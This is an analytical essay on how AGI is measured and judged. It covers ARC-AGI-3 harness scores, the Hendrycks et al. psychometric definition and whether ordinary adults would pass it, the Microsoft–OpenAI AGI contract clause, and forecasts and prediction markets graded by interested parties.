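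The table combines ARC Prize's verified results with the newest Standard scores, which come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The first two models took the test before the Foundation introduced the Provider Adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
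| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't include the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% score. It was probably the Provider Adapter, because the list's scores for the three models below GPT-5.6 Sol whose harness is known all match Provider Adapter results.

Scores under the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. Conditions stayed much the same from March, and the formula changed little after April, so most of this rise must come from the models. Some of it may reflect practice on similar games. The Foundation suspects that this kind of practice inflated scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Whether the models gained from better reasoning or from practice, the rise suggests that they could not already play well in March.

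The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games and only lets the model keep its own train of thought. Constantin (2026) gives this software too much credit in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, which attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to it. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, so the Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness treats all developers' models alike, which makes it fairer for comparing developers.

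Memory also affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the tester allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning.

Scores from harnesses built for the benchmark are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened in the game and use it to plan. They reached 99% in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but used the second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. In August NVIDIA (2026) took Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100% with its own agent system. Both teams used the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

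The Foundation's contest is a better test because entrants must run their systems offline on hidden games. Faisal reports that the winning team scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code for each game. Purpose-built harnesses can thus work on games their designers have never seen, contrary to what the Foundation concluded in March. But these systems were designed for this type of game, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would handle anything else.

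The scores below 1% in March therefore mainly reflected inability, though the formula exaggerated it and the test conditions lowered the scores further, by an uncertain amount. If better memory had tripled Opus 4.6's score, as it nearly did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the result would still have been only 1.5%. The jump on tr87 suggests that the right harness could have added far more on some games, though on others, such as bp35, it would have added nothing.

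## A definition built from human psychology, and whether most people would pass it

Each ARC-AGI benchmark covers one kind of problem, so even a perfect score leaves most abilities untested. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover them all. Its 33 authors include the psychologist Kevin McGrew, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

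### Ten areas and a score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of mental abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many kinds of test and finding which scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

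The definition leaves out abilities that need a body, such as touch and movement, and sorts the rest into ten areas worth 10 points each. A system that earns all 100 points is AGI.

| Area | One of the things a full score requires | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know two sciences at the level of a first university course | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
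| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Beat 90% of people at pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, and not invent facts | 4 | 4 |
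| Visual processing | Read clocks, rotate shapes mentally and generate a short video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech recorded in a noisy place | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React, read and do sums as fast as an average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark, but two graders may reach different totals. Aguilera Briones praises the definition for fixing its areas in advance, since nobody can drop one after seeing which a system fails. But the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at every step.

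Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model* still relied on the 2025 scores that November, when much stronger models were available. GPT-5's 57% is therefore a poor guide to what current systems would score.

### What the total hides

A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth scores 90%. If the tenth is long-term memory storage, the system can't learn a coworker's name or remember yesterday's instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and recommend publishing the score for each area along with the total.

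The official pass mark is 100%, which a system reaches only with full marks in every area, so high scores in some areas can't make up for low scores in others. The total is misleading when someone lowers the pass mark or takes 90% to mean nine tenths of the way to AGI. The next table applies four possible rules to the two models.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks in at least one area | Fail | Pass |
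| An average of at least 50% | Fail | Pass |
| At least half marks in every area | Fail, in eight areas | Fail, in five areas |
| Full marks in every area | Fail | Fail |

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a strict version of the third rule. A system has to reach a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for a family is its worst result on any of that family's sets of tests.

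However, the worst of several results is partly bad luck. Suppose a system's true level in one family is 70, the threshold is 65 and each result has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The system would fail a single set of tests 16% of the time, but it would fail at least one of five sets 58% of the time. A tester could avoid most of these false fails by averaging the results within each family, while still requiring the system to pass every family.

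### Workarounds that earn no credit

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory partly because the tests don't allow workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". Their main example is the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Developers often paste in a project's whole history so that the model doesn't have to remember it. Another example is internet search, which can stop a model from inventing facts that it can't recall. The tester rules out both by asking the memory questions in a new session with external tools switched off.

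GPT-5 would have fallen short even without the rule. Full credit for memory storage would have added 10 points and full credit for not inventing facts another 4, bringing its score to 71%. But a later system that mastered everything else would score 86% with the rule and 100% without it.

A model could stay unchanged after training but store every conversation in an archive and search it before acting. After a year in an office, it might know each client's history, have stopped repeating its early mistakes and do the job as well as an experienced colleague. Such a system might be obviously general, but if the archive counts as an external tool, then under the definition it has no long-term memory and can never be AGI. A person would keep the same knowledge in the brain, but it is hard to see why general intelligence should depend on where knowledge is stored.

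It is also unclear what counts as a workaround. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that sometimes writes out its reasoning before it answers. This uses a strength in writing to make up for weaker reasoning, but the model lost no points for it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts are inefficient and expensive, but they can be both and still serve as memory.

The best reply is that a substitute may work on the test and fail elsewhere. An archive returns only what the system searches for, while an experienced colleague may notice, without searching, that a new complaint resembles one from last spring. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that long contexts break down on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. They allow for designs unlike the human one, suggesting that a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters could serve as its memory.

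This reply is a better argument for harder memory tests than for a ban on archives. If archives fall short, a test lasting several weeks should detect it, and there is little reason to withhold the points if no test can.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind prefer to judge the whole system, including any built-in tools, and take no position on how memory should work. They admit that a history quiz measures only the ability to search if the system can look up the answers, and they suggest giving the same tools to the people who supply the human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 now reports scores both with and without the developer's own memory software, which would be a sensible compromise here too.

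### Whether a well-educated adult would score 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues give total scores for two models but none for a person. Their scoring rules suggest that very few people would get 100%. Full marks on Raven's matrices require a result at the 90th percentile of a human population, so about nine in ten people would lose points there. For science, they suggest giving full marks for the top grade in Advanced Placement exams in two subjects. American pupils take these exams at the level of a first university course, and the top grade often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher.

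Another sixteen tests, ten of speed and six of fluency, compare the system with an average or typical well-educated adult. About half of well-educated adults are below average on any one of these tests. If the results were independent, about one in 65,536 would reach the average on all sixteen.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the share of adults who are above average on every test is higher than it would be if scores were independent. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of being above average on all of n tests is 1/(n + 1). With sixteen tests, that is one adult in 17. Even if the scores were perfectly correlated, half of adults would fail.

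The paper partly concedes this in its list of limitations, where 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested. Such a person is much rarer than the well-educated adult in the definition. Some people would also lose points for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A deaf historian, for example, would lose about nine points on the listening tests.

As it stands, the definition would wrongly fail nearly all well-educated adults, even though it is modeled on them. Hendrycks and colleagues could fix this by giving the tests to a sample of such adults and setting the pass mark from their scores.

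### Other choices of reference human

Most other definitions of AGI have the same problem, and some have it worse.

| What the system has to match | Would one ordinary person pass? |
|---|---|
| The median adult in each of ten mental faculties | About one person in 11, if the faculties correlate at 0.5 |
| The median skilled adult at most tasks | Almost certainly not |
| Humans at most economically valuable work | No |
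| Workers in half of all jobs, after training | Perhaps, depending on how one counts jobs |
| Any human at anything | No |

The first row comes from Burnell and colleagues, who want to compare systems' learning, reasoning, social cognition and other faculties with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware. They set no pass mark for AGI, but they say that a system below the median in one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, about ten in 11 people also have significant cognitive weaknesses.

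A tester could set the minimum for each faculty at a level that 99.5% of people reach. Ten such minimums would exclude at most 5% of people, however scores across the faculties correlate, and would still exclude a system with no long-term memory.

Google DeepMind's earlier scheme, "Levels of AGI", compares systems with skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists its thresholds. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most tasks, and the next levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and better performance than any human. If "skilled" means people who already practise the skill, a nurse would have to match the typical accountant at accounting and the typical translator at translating to be rated "Competent". Almost everyone would fall into the level below, "Emerging", along with the AI systems of about 2024.

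The scheme also treats generality as all or nothing, a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered, and an ordinary person could fall in the middle of that scale.

OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" is stricter still, because no one can do most of the work in an economy, let alone better than the people who do it for a living. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, also see a value judgment in the phrase, because it makes unpaid work count for less. They describe a related proposal by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Another proposal, which most people would also fail, would have a machine turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

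A milder version would require a system to be able to do half of all jobs after the usual training. Allowing for training makes a big difference, because a person who now does one job could learn many others. The result also depends on how jobs are counted. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, and the ten easiest to learn employ 60% of its workers. Someone who could learn only those ten could do 60% of all jobs if each worker's job is counted separately, but only 10% if each occupation is counted once.

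The last standard is the ability to do anything that any human can do. A system would need the skills of a surgeon, a chess champion and a concert pianist, and no person has ever had them all. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition is similar, but concerns learning skills rather than already having them.

### One person or all of humanity

A definition of general intelligence that excludes almost everyone looks faulty. People are the only widely accepted examples of general intelligence, so they are the only group that can be used to check a test for false negatives. If most people fail the test, it is wrong about most of the cases where the answer is known. It may also make human-level AI seem further away than it is, because critics can point to missing abilities that most people also lack.

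The usual reply is that AGI should match humanity as a whole. People care about AGI largely because it might do science, run companies or replace workers, and all of this takes many specialists. Copies of one model can also work as a lawyer, a programmer and a tutor at the same time, whereas a person who trains as a lawyer gives up most other careers. Comparing a single model with a whole workforce therefore makes some sense.

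This justifies measuring AI against humanity, but not calling the result "human-level". Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and they don't require that of AGI.

If humanity can combine its specialists, a fair comparison should also let AI combine a chess program, a translation program and thousands of others. A bundle of narrow programs would then pass the test, which the unity clause in the Metaculus question was written to prevent.

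### The claim that current systems already qualify

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego compared AI with a single person and concluded in a Nature comment that AGI had arrived. According to Johnson's account for the university, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human kind of mind. People have false memories, they say, so a model that invents facts can still be generally intelligent. They also think it can do without a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking did his work almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

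Chen and his colleagues look at three tiers of evidence instead of a single test, as people do when they judge each other. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert work, such as a gold medal at an olympiad or solving problems at PhD level in several fields. The third is a revolutionary scientific discovery. They think that leading models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third. The tiers are evidence, not requirements, so a person with no medals can still count as generally intelligent.

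Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant coping flexibly with new situations, and that success on known tests doesn't show this ability. In one study they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people withheld judgment. This is a weakness, but confidence is a form of behaviour, so a broader test would have detected it. The objection is also slightly awkward for Marcus, because the definition he co-wrote is itself a long list of tests.

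Other critics doubt that any behaviour could be enough to show general intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers know language models produce their answers by predicting the next piece of text, so we can explain those answers without assuming the models are intelligent. He would accept that a system was AGI only if its known mechanism could not explain its behaviour. But the behaviour of any computer program follows from its mechanism, so it seems that no machine could meet this standard. A complete account of how neurons work would not show that people lack intelligence either.

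*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the choice between testing results and testing human-like processes as another value judgment. A tester who chooses processes has to say which ones count, and risks excluding a general system that works differently from a person.

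### Why uneven ability makes every pass mark contestable

The expert tier in the Nature comment assumes that skills go together as they do in people. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly read a clock and remember yesterday's conversation, so nobody checks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero in visual reasoning, which includes a clock-reading test. It also got zero on a card game where the player has to notice that the sorting rule has changed.

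Newer models have probably closed some of these gaps. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have mastered the games in ARC-AGI-3 without noticing how rules work. AI systems have also improved at mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down the first AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were merely obscure. That objection doesn't apply to Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, which had defeated experts for 80 years before an OpenAI model disproved it, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. But a tester still can't infer from this result whether a system can recall a short story two days later.

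Uneven abilities also weaken the case for using human tests on AI. A short test works for people because psychologists have checked that its score predicts much else about them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that Raven's matrices may not predict an AI's other abilities, which is why they give all ten areas equal weight. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites research in which language models' scores on human psychological tests did not predict their ranking on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks.

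If a system's abilities are even, it hardly matters whether the tester averages its scores or requires a pass in every area. A system that scored between 55% and 60% in every area would pass a mark of 50% under either rule. GPT-5 has about the same average, but it fails if it must reach the mark in every area. Neither rule is obviously right. A system with amnesia can pass on its average. Requiring a pass in every area delays the verdict until the weakest ability reaches human level, which is much too late for a safety rule because the other abilities may be far beyond that level by then.

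*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea of a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. If that is right, a profile of a system's abilities describes it better than any pass mark could. But bets and contract clauses about AGI need a yes or a no, so someone still has to turn the profile into one.

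## Who gives the verdict: the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement and forecasts graded by their authors

Adjudication, the final decision on whether a system meets the criteria, can go wrong even when the tasks are sound and nobody disputes the results. The judge may have a stake in the answer, or may have to interpret wording that nobody thought through. Under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's directors originally had to decide whether the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, and a yes would have cut Microsoft, its largest investor, off from its best technology.

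### OpenAI's board and the $100 billion threshold

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its "pre-AGI" technology. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract repeats the standard in OpenAI's charter, that AGI must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The exact threshold matters far more in a contract than in the charter, where the phrase explains the company's mission. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of whether anyone could measure such performance before a system is in use, or while legal and ethical concerns slow its adoption.

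According to OpenAI's web page on its structure, which VentureBeat quoted in November 2023, the six directors of the OpenAI nonprofit would determine when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, cited as a safeguard that most directors were supposed to hold no equity in the company.

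That rule dealt with greed, but the directors had another reason to declare that AGI had been reached. Doing so would have freed the nonprofit's most powerful technology from its commercial obligations. The charter says the directors' main duty is to humanity, and they might sincerely have thought this would benefit it. The arrangement therefore encouraged a false pass. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to the arrangement but warned that Microsoft's interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's.

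Microsoft soon had some influence over the choice of directors. Later that month the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days under a new board. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft's leaders discussed candidates for that board with Altman by text message and rejected some of them. Microsoft had no seat on the board. The documents are a partial record that Musk's side selected, but they show that the company with the most to lose from a declaration of AGI helped choose the people who could make one.

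Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed on a financial threshold for AGI in 2023, according to a December 2024 report by The Information that Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The report said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system had to satisfy both.

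The profit threshold makes sense as protection for an investor. Microsoft had put in about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The threshold meant that OpenAI's board couldn't declare AGI the following year and walk away from the deal. But profit is a poor measure of general intelligence, because a profit test can pass systems that aren't general and fail ones that are.

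A narrow product could reach the threshold. Suppose 500 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot that writes well but can't learn anything new after its training. That brings in $120 billion a year, and at a 20% profit margin, total profits pass $100 billion in a little over four years. The charter's definition should still exclude the chatbot. But a board that could point to $100 billion in profits would find it much easier to argue that its systems also outperformed people at "most" valuable work, since nobody had said how to measure that.

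A general system could just as easily miss the threshold. OpenAI might keep it in-house to do research, or hold it back because it was dangerous. If several companies had equally capable systems, competition might push prices down to the cost of running them, leaving little profit for anyone. OpenAI has also promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Keeping that promise could mean never reaching the $100 billion.

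The words "ability to generate" could also be disputed, because they could refer to profits already earned or to a forecast. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, The Decoder reports. If it earned $10 billion that year and doubled its profit every year after, its total would pass $100 billion in 2032. If a forecast is enough, an optimist could have claimed years earlier that OpenAI had the ability, pointing to revenue that rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire.

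A date of 2032 would have made the clause nearly worthless to OpenAI, because Microsoft's access was due to run only until 2030. Accounts differ on whether a declaration of AGI could have ended that access sooner. The Decoder cites a source who said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not OpenAI had reached AGI. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* describes a decision by OpenAI's board as the only risk to Microsoft's access, and GeekWire interprets the court documents the same way.

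### From an expert panel to fixed dates

OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025 and needed Microsoft's consent, because the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft the right to approve such changes. A large investment from SoftBank also depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. This gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position when the two companies renegotiated the clause.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The new terms also reduced the effect of a confirmed declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Confirmation would still end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though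 that access would lapse after 2030 anyway.

Those payments show why the companies needed an outsider. OpenAI was paying 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, or about $4 billion a year at 2025's revenue. Suppose a mistaken verdict of "not AGI" costs OpenAI that $4 billion, and a mistaken verdict of "AGI" costs it $1 billion in legal fees and lost goodwill. OpenAI should then declare AGI whenever the probability that its system is general exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If Microsoft's costs are the reverse, it should resist until the probability reaches 80%. At 50%, both companies could be honest about the evidence and still give opposite verdicts.

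The panel removed that conflict but introduced two other weaknesses. It could only verify a declaration by OpenAI, so it would never assess a general system that OpenAI chose not to declare. Outsiders also couldn't predict its ruling. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. If the $100 billion threshold still applied, the panel's job might have been closer to auditing than to testing intelligence.

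In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is very probably right, though the companies published only a summary of the terms.

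| Version | Who decides | What OpenAI gains from a yes | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's board | Freedom from Microsoft's licence for its new systems | False pass |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | The board, once profits of about $100 billion are within its systems' ability | The same | False fail |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | An end to the payments, to Microsoft's exclusivity and to its access to research methods | Either, depending on unpublished criteria |
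| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms | None, because there is no verdict |

Microsoft and OpenAI no longer need to judge whether AGI has arrived, because their agreement uses fixed dates instead. Neither company can gain by arguing over what counts as intelligence. When OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, no published term of the agreement depended on whether he was right. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer says that the board will determine when the company has reached AGI.

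If a declaration of AGI under the old clause had been challenged in court, the judge could hardly have avoided technical questions and might have had to decide what AGI means. The judge in Musk's lawsuit avoided defining AGI. That case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and she told jurors that "this isn’t a technical case", according to The Information.

### Cotra grades her own forecasts

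Forecasters who grade themselves have less money at stake, but they face some of the same difficulties. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. She reviewed all ten predictions that August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

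Some of Cotra's forecasts were easy to grade. She had asked whether AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and several systems got perfect scores in July. No AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and she was confident she would have heard if one had.

The harder mathematical task was to write, from scratch, a paper that could get into a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By late July AI agents were settling open questions so often that Cotra decided this prediction had "clearly fallen". When she said so on X, several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. A formal proof checker had verified the results, but the task also required writing them up. Cotra then called the prediction ambiguous. She still considered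 it "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she wrote it.

Her wording combined several requirements that usually go together in people. A mathematician who proves an important theorem can nearly always write it up, so "write a paper" seemed a natural way to say "do important mathematics", but AI agents can do one without the other. The phrase "could get published" is also hard to apply, because the judge has to imagine what a journal's referees would say about a paper nobody has submitted.

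One common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast then gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. None of Cotra's other four harder tasks had clearly been completed by August, so counting the mathematics paper as a success, which is debatable, would quadruple her average penalty for the five from 0.04 to 0.16.

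Cotra's ruling lowered her own score, which makes it more believable. But forecasters can have interests besides their scores. Cotra thinks that AI could soon start to improve itself extremely fast, and a yes fits that view better than a no. She also acknowledges that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. Forecasts limited to tasks that are easy to judge may therefore overstate how quickly AI is progressing in general.

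The two AI models sometimes disagreed about the easier tasks, such as organising a birthday party for about 20 children. Fable judged that an AI had probably done this without anyone documenting it, while Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but left the verdict unclear. Fable also initially counted a coherent four-minute video as achieved. When Cotra asked both models for the best actual examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for examples is an easy way to check for overly generous verdicts, but it is biased against tasks that people do in private.

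### The Olympiad wager

The dispute over Cotra's paper began after the results were in, but traders on a better-known forecast had a similar argument beforehand. In a discussion that the AI researcher Paul Christiano summarised in February 2022, he put the chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, put it at 16% or more. To count, the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on. A play-money market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

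Yudkowsky had spotted a problem with the wording at the start. The two men were borrowing their terms from an existing challenge that also required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. He called this requirement the sort of "foolish little real-world obstacle" that can keep people from judging a claim true when the technology already exists, and said his 16% was for the capability existing by the end of 2025.

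Early in 2025, traders asked whether a new OpenAI model could settle the market by doing well on the 2024 problems. One thought it should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them, since the question was about what AI could do. Another quoted the requirement that the AI predate the contest and bet 10,000 units of play money on "no". A third explained that the requirement was meant to prevent contamination, because a model older than the problems can't have trained on their solutions.

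One trader worried that Yudkowsky or Christiano might declare the prediction right in spirit but wrong by the letter, leaving the market with no clear answer. Christiano then joined the discussion and said that he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad, with an AI built before it, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. The contest was still months away, so traders could adjust their bets to his ruling.

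Cotra notes in her review that models reached gold at the 2025 Olympiad, the result Christiano had said would count. The market resolved on 9 December, nearly five months after the contest.

A different criterion for the same contest would have favoured the other side, because every model failed the sixth problem in 2025. Christiano had first given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his rule was usually the sixth. He said he would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing them all, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. In 2022, winning gold seemed close enough in difficulty that he raised his estimate only to 8% for it.

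Under the market's own rule, an acknowledgement from either man was enough, so Yudkowsky could have settled it alone, even though a yes made his forecast look better. This weakness did no obvious harm. A concession from Christiano would be much stronger evidence because it would go against his own forecast. Christiano has since become a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board once had the power to declare AGI.

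### Experts as judges of "weak AGI"

Traders on another Manifold market bet on whether "weak AGI" would arrive by the end of 2025. The market was based on the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, but would resolve to yes only if industry experts agreed. One trader refused to bet on those terms, arguing that people who sell AI have a reason to exaggerate what it can do and that relying on them was "like asking the car salesmen how good the car is". The trader wanted a scientific test, such as the Turing test.

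Another trader replied that the Turing test wasn't well defined either, and that language models did surprisingly well on tests while struggling in actual use. Both traders had a point. Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang help run companies that profit from the belief that AGI has arrived. But until April 2026, an expert at Microsoft had a commercial reason to deny that OpenAI had reached AGI.

The market's creator promised to resolve it to yes if he believed that a system qualified and a majority of experts agreed. He would judge for himself what the experts thought, and he admitted that "majority" was vague and that he would use common sense. He was also betting on no, an outcome he would help to decide. He explained that he more or less expected a system to qualify but doubted that experts would recognise it, so he was betting on a false fail.

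Unlike the Metaculus criteria, the creator's discretion meant that the question could resolve yes even if nobody held a Turing test of the Loebner kind. When a trader asked what would happen if there were no such test but experts thought a system would pass one, his answer allowed for a yes, so the end of the Loebner Prize didn't have to delay the verdict. But his discretion also left bettors unsure how he would decide. Another trader asked about a system that experts called weak AGI although it definitely couldn't complete Montezuma's Revenge, and got no answer.

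### Rules, interested parties and panels

| Judge | Predictability | Resistance to loopholes | Ability to correct bad wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | High if the wording is clear | Blocks only the loopholes its author foresaw | None |
| Interested party | Low, unless the judge rules in advance | Good against loopholes that would hurt the judge | High, but corrections may favour the judge |
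| Independent panel | Low until it publishes its criteria | Good if it can examine how the system passed | High if its mandate allows it |

Even with a fixed rule, someone has to establish the facts. The Olympiad rule depended on when a developer had built its model, and a trader pointed out that a company might keep such a model secret. Often only the developer knows the facts, which is also a problem when the Metaculus questions are resolved on a developer's statement.

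An interested party is sometimes the best-informed judge available, as Cotra was of what she had meant by her forecast. She gave her reasoning for each task, so readers could check it and regrade the list if they disagreed. A declaration by OpenAI's board would have taken effect at once, so Microsoft would have had no such remedy.

Using several independent judges can reduce the effect of individual mistakes. If each of three experts is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If the definition wrongly includes a profit threshold, three conscientious experts will apply it and be wrong, unless they have the power to set it aside. The committee for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager has some power of this kind, but it is only partly independent because each bettor fills one of the three seats.

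### The letter and the spirit

The best argument for strict literal resolution is that people bet and sign contracts based on the wording they can read. A trader can work out the implications of a rule that the AI must predate the contest, but not of an intention that its author may describe differently once the results are known. Cotra's account of what she was thinking in January appears honest, but she gave it from memory seven months later. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist have gone further. The Decoder reports that they aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to "define what that means" when the time comes.

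Judges who read the rules literally also protect clauses whose purpose isn't obvious. The rule that the AI must be older than the problems guards against contamination, but it looked like a technicality to the trader who wanted to count the 2024 test. A judge who waived it to follow the spirit of the rules would have removed that safeguard.

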